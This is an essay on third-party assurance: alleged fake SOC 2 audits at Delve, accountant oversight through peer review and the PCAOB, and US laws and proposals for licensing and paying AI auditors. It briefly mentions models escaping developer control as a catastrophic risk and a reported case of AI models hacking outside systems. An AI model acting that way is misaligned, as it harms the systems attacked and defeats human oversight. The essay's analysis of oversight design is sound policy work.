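### Delve: the allegations and the denial

Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to build Delve, a company that sold software for passing security audits. It soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve promised clients SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates within days.

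On 19 March 2026 an anonymous employee of one of Delve's clients, writing as DeepDelver, accused Delve of faking the process. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, described software that offered clients minutes of board meetings that never happened, three invented security incidents and a standard list of ten risks, all of which clients could accept with a click. Delve also published a page for each client listing its security measures, and the page for DeepDelver's employer showed a full list before the employer had done any work. Delve first quoted the employer $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 included, when the employer mentioned a competitor.

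An independent accountant must design and carry out the tests for a SOC 2 report and sign it. The most serious allegation, made by DeepDelver, is that Delve wrote the tests and conclusions itself, and that two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of its clients over six months and signed what Delve gave them.

The evidence came from a spreadsheet that anyone could open and that exposed hundreds of clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors, and that all 259 type II reports contained identical conclusions by the auditor. The accountant Oliver recounts in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver separately compared 322 of the public security pages and found the same set of controls on 321.

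Shared wording alone proves little, because accountants use standard text for much of a report, but shared conclusions are harder to explain. According to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, every type II report contained the phrase "Because there no security incidents reported". Even if each company had a 99% chance of having no incident during the months its report covered, the chance that all 259 had none would be only about 7%. This suggests that someone wrote the sentence without looking at each company's record. It doesn't show who wrote it or whether the auditors later tested anything, but their working papers would.

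Delve denied the accusations. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, adding that independent auditors reviewed the evidence and issued the final documents. It said the supposedly fake evidence was ordinary templates and that clients could choose their own auditors. In April its founders apologised for the inconvenience in a video and offered free repeat audits. They also said that a malicious actor had bought Delve's service under false pretences and taken company data. Accorp publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

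Delve's defence leaves open whether the auditors did any independent work. If they did none, customers who relied on their reports would be no better off, even if Delve never signed one.

### What has happened since

Delve's investors acted first. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed the company, asked it to leave in early April. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Insight Partners, which had led Delve's $32 million funding round, briefly took down its article about the investment, WeMoral reports. Neither step shows that the accusations are true, since an investor can leave a company because it has become an embarrassment.

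The lawsuits arose from a data breach. Attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, widely used AI software whose developer had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate through Delve. The code was available for about 40 minutes on 27 March. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, was among those affected, and personal data on more than 40,000 people may have leaked.

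In April two people sued Mercor, LiteLLM's developer and Delve in a federal court in Texas. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary, their complaint alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports and that companies such as Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates. The auditors are not among the named defendants. LiteLLM's developer has since left Delve and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor. The plaintiffs treat this as an admission, but a company could equally do this because its customers no longer trust its certificates.

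On 21 April two law firms filed another class action in California over the breach, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. According to WeMoral, a suit filed in the same court that day names Delve. The claims against Delve remain allegations. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that an honest audit would have made a difference, but a company can pass a thorough SOC 2 examination and still have its passwords stolen.

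The accountants' institute AICPA responded more cautiously. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, it says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, but it reports no findings. If it finds that auditors broke professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review, it will act against those who are members. It can also refer cases to the state boards that license accountants. The accreditor ANAB gives only one-word reasons for suspensions, so an outsider could not tell whether any of them had to do with Delve.

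### Accountants reviewing accountants

AICPA supervises SOC 2 work through peer review, in which one accounting firm examines another's files, normally every three years. The firm under review selects and pays its reviewer, and AICPA (2026) answers firms' questions about how to find one and what to ask. The client-pays model therefore applies both to the software company's audit and to the review of its auditor.

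Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed 100 reports a month could issue 1,800 by then, while truthfully telling customers that it was enrolled in peer review.

Accountants had noticed the warning signs before the Delve accusations. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes software vendors with networks of small accounting firms and marketing that alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of these reports, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". Schellman competes with these firms for clients, but anyone with five of the reports could have checked his claim.

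In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers to make much the same comparison. Reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, because a copied report can look convincing by itself. If a firm's timetable seems unreasonably short or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare about five engagements from different partners, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Work that doesn't meet the standards counts as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or have an outsider review finished work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

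This check takes little effort and is well suited to catching mass-produced reports, though an auditor could defeat it by having software vary the wording. The AICPA has also addressed the business ties behind the reports. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) tells members to look closely at the terms of any contract with a software vendor whose customers they audit.

AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria, sells guides and courses on using them and, as Bramwell reported, now has a joint AI certification with AIUC. A scandal would damage all of these, so AICPA has a reason to be strict, but also a reason not to publicise how many past reports were worthless.

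### The PCAOB

Peer review covers SOC 2 reports, which date from 2011, and it once covered the auditors of large American public companies. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, received a favourable report from its competitor Deloitte in its last review before it collapsed. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to take over supervising public company audits.

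The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the strongest existing model for supervising paid assessors. Audit firms must register with it before auditing a public company. It writes the auditing standards, inspects audits, and can fine or bar firms. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on public companies, which cannot choose their inspector or withhold payment from a strict one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB.

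Inspectors read an audit's working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found too little evidence in 34% of the audits they inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The four largest American firms did better, at 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors pick many audits for their risk and concentrate on the hardest parts. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

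Even after more than twenty years of inspections, experienced auditors with detailed standards often fail to gather enough evidence. AI assessors have vaguer standards and no inspector, so they are unlikely to do better.

Inspection appears to help. Some foreign governments used to keep PCAOB inspectors out, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. In 2016 he reported that the auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or that its controls had serious weaknesses. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but its findings agree with the evidence from Gujarat.

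A supervisor can find bad work without stopping it. According to Oliver, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits it inspected, yet the firm faced minimal consequences for years. In 2024 the SEC charged the firm with fabricating audit documents, in a case that affected more than 1,500 filings, and barred it from auditing public companies.

Supervisors can also become too close to the firms they supervise. KPMG hired staff from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so it could revise those files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The PCAOB also has political opponents. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the plan did not pass the Senate. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the board has since published a draft strategic plan for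 2026 to 2030.

### A standards board for AI audits

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent body that would decide how auditors should examine AI. They think fixed standards can't keep up with AI. A standard written for ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been badly out of date a year later, after new models and new uses for them appeared. A board could issue guidance continuously, as accounting boards do when companies invent new kinds of transactions.

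Under the proposal, auditors would examine the finished model and the whole process of building it, starting with the training data. They would also look at the developer's safety culture, for example by surveying staff and checking whether people who report problems get a response. Manheim and colleagues prefer broad principles with adaptable rules beneath them. They argue that if a rule sets a maximum score for risk or bias, companies will save money by getting as close to the maximum as they can. In Gujarat, readings clustered just under the limit, which fits this concern, though the auditors there invented many of the readings.

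Two of their recommendations would address weaknesses in present practice. Auditors would report the dangerous behaviour they found even if the developer fixed it before release. Otherwise a developer can use the audit to find and fix problems, and the public sees only the clean result. Confidentiality agreements between auditors and developers would also be public, so that readers know what an auditor may not tell them. An individual auditor who insisted on this might lose the contract, but if a rule bound all auditors, the developer could not switch to a more lenient one.

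Manheim and colleagues leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition of AI companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies. The coalition would also decide whether the board should only publish standards or also accredit auditors, a task that some American proposals give to state registries. These choices would largely determine the board's strength. One of the paper's main models, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes accounting rules for companies but doesn't inspect auditors. An AI board built on that model could tell auditors to report every failure but would have no way to check whether they did.

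Companies could capture the board as well. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not solve this problem by itself, though they expect its open work to make progress, or the lack of it, easier to see. They want developers to take an active part because the industry will change its habits only if it accepts the standards. The European committee on AI standards also admitted industry experts, and companies ended up with the largest share of the seats. A board that depended on voluntary contributions from developers would have another reason not to offend them.

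The PCAOB is partly protected from industry pressure because its levy is compulsory and the law allows no more than two of its five members to be accountants. Giving an AI board similar protection would take an act of Congress or its equivalent elsewhere. A coalition of companies and auditors could set up a voluntary board much sooner, but any developer that disliked its standards could leave.

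## American laws and proposals for licensed AI auditors

Several American plans for AI auditing would have the government license private assessors and leave the examinations to them. The idea owes much to the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield and to Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that legislatures and agencies are too slow to turn legal duties into technical requirements for AI. It adds that industry standards bodies have the technical skill but make choices that elected governments ought to make, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

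In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome and private regulators work out how to reach it. The outcome could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent bank transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage protected groups. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve the outcome. The law requires each company to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor the company and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better regulatory technology, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions.

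Clients would still choose their own regulator, so they could look for a lenient one. The first version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because the government would set the required level and a regulator that fell short should lose its licence.

This works only if the government can measure the outcome. Suppose it allows one fraud in every 10,000 transactions. A bank with ten million transactions a month may have at most 1,000 frauds, and officials can soon see which regulator's banks exceed the limit. Catastrophes are much harder to measure regulators by. Suppose the companies under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1% chance. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 99% under the strict regulator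 and about 90% under the lenient one, so officials would most likely see two clean records. For such risks, the government has to judge regulators by their methods.

Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a related model in which the private body is an independent verification organisation (IVO). It sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside group that promotes it. An IVO has less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators because it examines an AI system and reports what it finds but cannot punish anyone.

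### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Many published descriptions of California's SB 813 are out of date because the bill changed so much in the legislature. An early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies, for three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could show otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this idea a "certification shield". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version, shows that lawmakers dropped the presumption when they replaced the attorney general's role with a new state commission.

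By June 2026 the commission was to write two kinds of standards, one for compliance with state law and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both kinds of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed these changes in a letter to the bill's author but still opposed the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate IVOs. Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed tests. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, can assess AI risks and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge clients market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

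The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity, among other things. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. It doesn't have to report how many clients passed, although an unusually high pass rate is one of the few signs of leniency an outsider could look for.

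No company has to hire an IVO. Larkfield could ignore the scheme or use it to impress customers, as it did with its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. California has in effect created state accreditation for AI assessors, and the value of that accreditation will depend on how carefully the agency chooses them.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, applies to more assessors. From 1 January 2029, it forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The requirement covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition, whose staff testified at hearings on both California bills, describes it as a ban on all unregistered AI audits. A firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 could probably continue without registering,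 unless it also judged whether they complied with such a law.

To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists any accreditations it holds, and describes its services and procedures. It does not have to pass an examination. The state publishes the details with a notice that it does not endorse the auditor. Once an auditor is registered, anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

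The rules on independence are stricter than those for registration. An auditor may not judge its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. It must refuse a client if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, but reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a responsible job at the client in the audited area during the previous 12 months.

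Lawmakers weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of completing its audit. The final law bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client only until the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for such a job can be lenient during the audit and apply afterward.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's own code and standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicating the profession's existing rules. But those standards also apply to SOC 2 reports, and the accountants' institute has had to tell its peer reviewers to look for copied reports.

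An audit report under AB 1405 must explain what the auditor left out and where it lacked evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the client. AB 1405 doesn't require the client to publish it or send it to the state, so a bank that wants to know about gaps in an audit of Larkfield would have to ask Larkfield.

### Illinois makes the audits compulsory

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

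According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. From 2028, they must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as through the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

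The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the threshold, whichever is later. The auditor needs proven expertise in the safety of frontier models. It must also be free from financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. This rule presumably concerns ties other than the audit fee, such as shares in the developer or a consulting contract, because hardly anyone could do the work if the fee counted as a conflict.

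According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois auditors check whether a developer complies with the law's section on frameworks, and their report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain their methods, according to the California committee's analysis. This should make Illinois audits easier to judge than many earlier outside tests, for which developers often didn't disclose the methods or who did the testing.

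The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. DLA Piper found no provision that expressly entitles any state body to see the full version. If an auditor found that the developer's model weights were easy to steal, the developer would have a good reason to keep that from the public, but the same redaction would hide it from the officials who enforce the law.

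Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that fails to have the audit done, or breaks other parts of the law, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost less than the maximum penalty, but the penalty gives a developer little reason to buy a thorough one.

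The Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors don't yet. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The law does allow almost 18 months for the profession to develop. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one.

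### States that chose disclosure or further study

New York's amended RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they manage risks but doesn't require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both it and California's frontier law, SB 53, as based on companies' own reports.

One draft of SB 53 would have required an annual independent audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but lawmakers dropped the clause before the bill became law in 2025. They also removed audit clauses from bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. The California committee linked these removals to an objection from business groups, which said in a letter about AB 1405 that the AI auditing "ecosystem" was "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that California needed rules on who may audit before it could make audits compulsory.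 SB 813 and AB 1405 contain some of those rules.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission on technology to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. According to DLA Piper, a second Virginia law, SB 384, also orders an evaluation of an IVO system.

### Federal bills and the developers' own plans

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a federal body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and write their conflict-of-interest rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents. The Center would receive the results, refer suspected violations for enforcement, and discipline IVOs that broke the rules. An IVO would also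 assess whether a developer's framework was adequate, which is a wider task than checking that the developer had followed it.

Newer bills have since overtaken this draft. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but those evaluators would not depend on the companies for their income.

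Anthropic has become more willing to accept binding rules. In 2024 it argued that third-party testing should probably become a legal requirement, but that developers, governments and academics first needed to experiment. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outsiders should test and audit frontier models before release, as regulators do with aircraft, and that the government should be able to block models that fail. He wants the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up AI research.

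In an accompanying proposal quoted by the California committee, Anthropic says evaluators should have no financial interest in the developer. They would read the developer's full risk report and state in a published review whether they agreed with it and whether the developer had removed too much from the public version. Anthropic also suggested that the government pay the evaluators or arrange a shared fund. No such fund existed when Anthropic hired Accenture three months later.

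CIO Dive reported that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments but called California's laws a step in the right direction. The Business Software Alliance, which lists OpenAI as a member, had sent its letter opposing SB 813 two weeks before the signing, though companies don't necessarily agree with everything their trade associations write.

### The White House accord

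The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers and has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

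The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories disagreed about how far it went. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already accepting responsibility for safety.

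Stan reports that in December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired in December 2026 could wait for the standards, but it would then judge the controls against standards its client had just written.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord has a more basic gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One could hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and its customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system.

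Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, outside review of auditors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules, which small evaluators might struggle to meet. But whatever her motives, the definitions are missing from the accord. Anthropic, for example, could probably satisfy it by using either Accenture, which is also an Anthropic customer, or METR, which is funded by donations.

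### The plans compared

The table sets the two enacted schemes beside the federal draft of June 2026, Anthropic's proposal and the accord.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's proposal | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is an audit compulsory?** | Yes, yearly | No | Yes, twice a year | Yes, regularly | No, but six companies have promised one |
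| **Who picks the assessor?** | The developer | The client | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, from qualified evaluators | The company |
| **Who pays?** | The developer | The client, at a reasonable rate | Presumably the developer | Preferably government or a shared fund | The company |
| **What does independence mean?** | No financial conflicts | No ties likely to impair judgement; no auditing one's own work | The federal Center would decide | No financial interest in the developer; no major personal conflicts | Not defined |
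| **What standard applies?** | The law and the developer's own framework | State law and recognised industry standards | The law, and whether the framework is adequate | The evaluator's own view of the developer's risk report | The company's own controls |
| **Who sees the full report?** | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | The client | The federal Center receives the results | The public, apart from confidential details | The board committee receives the auditor's reports |
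| **What does a pass earn?** | A favourable public report | Evidence that may help in court | Evidence of compliance | Permission to release the model, under Amodei's plan | Nothing formal |
| **What can a failure trigger?** | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Nothing automatic | Referral for enforcement | A block on release, under Amodei's plan | Repairs, overseen by the board committee |

Neither enacted scheme is a regulatory market in Hadfield and Clark's sense. Illinois requires companies to buy audits but doesn't license the auditors. California will designate auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. Neither state has set a measurable safety outcome that auditors must achieve.

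California also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an audit done under Illinois law could count as an audit of controls needed under California law. The auditor would then have to register in California from 2029.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

Under the Illinois law, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous and the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, but the developer chooses the thresholds.

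Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing a model that can carry out more than 5 of 50 test attacks, and its new model carries out 8. The developer could hold the model back, or it could raise the limit to 10, release the model, and publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days, as the law requires. An auditor who arrived six months later could truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework.

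The law may also discourage precise promises, because a developer that sets a limit of 5 attacks can plainly break it and face a penalty. A vaguer promise of "appropriate safeguards" gives the auditor little to test. Auditors of Europe's large online platforms had a similar problem when platforms defined their own benchmarks for compliance.

There is still a reasonable case for the Illinois approach. No one has agreed on how capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous to release, so lawmakers would probably have chosen badly if they had written a number into the statute. Because the frameworks are public, researchers and journalists can compare them and criticise a developer that relaxes its limits. An auditor can also discover broken promises that outsiders would miss. According to Basu, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal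 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a developer promises in its framework that managers will act on such warnings, an auditor who interviews staff and reads the records might discover that they didn't.

The Great American AI Act draft and Anthropic's proposal would both ask the assessor to judge whether the developer's approach is good enough. That would expose a weak framework, but it would also require more judgement from someone the developer may have chosen and paid. Such an open question leaves plenty of room for unconscious bias. An Illinois auditor has a narrower task, but it leaves less room for bias in the client's favour.

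### Legal protection and lenient certificates

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets a stated condition, such as holding a certificate. Supporters want this protection to make voluntary certification worth paying for. A developer that expects to save money in court has a reason to submit to an examination that no law requires, and if the certifier is strict, the developer has to become safer to get the protection.

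The same protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm that leads to $500 million in damages, an expected cost of $5 million a year. If a certificate halves the chance that the victims win, it saves the developer $2.5 million a year. A strict certifier demands $3 million a year in extra safety work, so the developer would lose $500,000 a year by using it. A lenient certifier demands no extra work, so the developer keeps the $2.5 million, less the certifier's fee. The safe harbour therefore rewards the developer for choosing the lenient certifier, at the victims' expense.

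The certifier's temptation grows too, because a client with $2.5 million a year at stake could offer $2 million in consulting work for a pass. For the assessor described earlier, with future profits worth $9 million, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would rise from 5.6% to about 22%.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, sceptical buyers limit how lenient a certifier can be, because they ignore certificates that mean too little. The early version of SB 813 would have weakened this limit, because courts would have started from the same presumption for every certified product, whichever designated body had certified it. An injured person would have had to gather the evidence to rebut that presumption, and the developer or the certifier would have held most of it. The attorney general could have refused to designate lenient bodies, but would first have had to identify them.

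The final law gives much less protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause refers to the audit, not its result. A developer could use a favourable audit to show that it took care, and a plaintiff could use an unfavourable one to show that the developer knew of a problem. Either side could question the auditor's thoroughness, so a superficial audit should be less persuasive in court than a careful one.

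The Business Software Alliance fears that even this clause will push companies to buy audits defensively, because a jury might ask why they didn't have one. It also points out that the bill doesn't explain who "identifies" a standard, or how. It asked lawmakers to state that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final law doesn't include that statement, but it does rule out liability based solely on failure to comply with a standard. If the Alliance is right, many of the first clients of California's auditors will want a document for their lawyers and will have little reason to pay for a deeper examination than a court is likely to demand.

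### Whether states are moving too early

The Business Software Alliance thinks California should decide which uses of AI need outside audits before it designates auditors. It notes that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an independent verification organization (IVO) and doesn't require accreditation or independently validated methods. A state designation could therefore give a weak assessor more credibility than it deserves. The Alliance prefers international standards and companies' own impact assessments, though those assessments leave customers relying on the company's word.

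The Alliance's objection and the earlier objection from California's business groups could together delay audits indefinitely. The business groups opposed relying on AI auditors because the profession had no standards or oversight, and the Alliance now opposes setting up that oversight because the state has not yet required audits.

Supporters of the California laws accept that the laws are incomplete. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that they are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected, and that audits work best against a defined set of expectations. The center also warns that it is still very difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Designating an assessor doesn't solve that problem, although SB 813 at least requires applicants to disclose their methods to the agency.

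The Transparency Coalition relies more on reputation. It compares IVOs to the large accounting firms and notes that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Andersen is an unusual case, and KPMG stayed in business after its scandal over confidential inspection lists. A frontier AI auditor might be even harder to replace, because few others have the expertise that Illinois requires.

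Illinois's first compulsory audits can begin on 1 January 2028. California has until the same day to decide how to designate IVOs, and its register may not open until a year later. Unless California finishes early or Congress acts, developers will choose their first Illinois auditors before any state has approved one.

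## Other ways to choose and pay assessors

A client has power over its assessor because it chooses and pays the assessor and decides whether to rehire it. Reformers have proposed giving these powers to a central fund, an insurer, the client's customers, charities or the government. Any of them would free the assessor from having to please the client, but each has interests of its own.

### Assignment by lot

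The simplest design is a central fund that collects a fee from every client, picks an assessor at random and pays it. Larkfield then can't hire a firm known for leniency or dismiss a strict one. It also can't hire four assessors and show the bank only the best result, which in the earlier example gave an unsafe system a 59% chance of passing. With one randomly chosen assessor, the chance is 20%, the assessors' ordinary error rate.

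Random assignment also removes a reward for good work. An assessor that gets the same number of clients whatever it does can save money by barely examining them, so somebody has to check its work. Suppose an auditor invents ten test results, and a second team does back-checks, repeating each test with a probability of one in five. The team has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of the ten. In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and back-checks together made auditors about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, but nobody knows how much random assignment achieved by itself.

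A lottery suits frontier AI less well, because there are few assessors and they specialise. Brundage and colleagues describe Apollo Research as focusing on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a draw from the whole list could assign SecureBio to test for deception. The fund could hold a separate draw for each speciality, but if a speciality has three assessors and two have ties to the developer, only one is left to choose.

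In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a similar system for credit ratings. The system would assign rating agencies to certain complex investments, so that issuers could no longer pick their own. The commission published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system.

### A levy spent by a clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse between AI developers and auditors. Developers that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee, and it would decide which auditor examined each developer. It would also accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and use the fees to help new audit firms enter the market.

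Developers could no longer reward mild auditors with more work or punish critical ones by withholding it. Garcia and Siegel Singh chose this design partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode neutral technical oversight by the government itself. In *Loper Bright*, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They therefore want Congress to have private auditors do the examining under federal supervision. However, the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and a president who could put pressure on an agency could presumably do the same to the clearinghouse.

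A plan published by Tech Policy Press would set the levy at 0.05% of what each company invests in developing general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at mid-2025 spending levels. That is in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. One big developer's contribution could pay for several of the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, with money left over for back-checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, and an independent non-profit would run it, choose the assessors and pay them.

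Both plans are weak because companies can decline to take part. Suppose five developers each pay $30 million, and one threatens to leave after a harsh audit. The auditor wouldn't lose any money, but the fund's managers could lose a fifth of their budget. They might assign that developer a more lenient auditor next time, and outsiders would find this hard to detect if the managers used their own judgement to assign auditors. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to withdraw their money, and assigning auditors by lot would prevent managers from choosing lenient ones.

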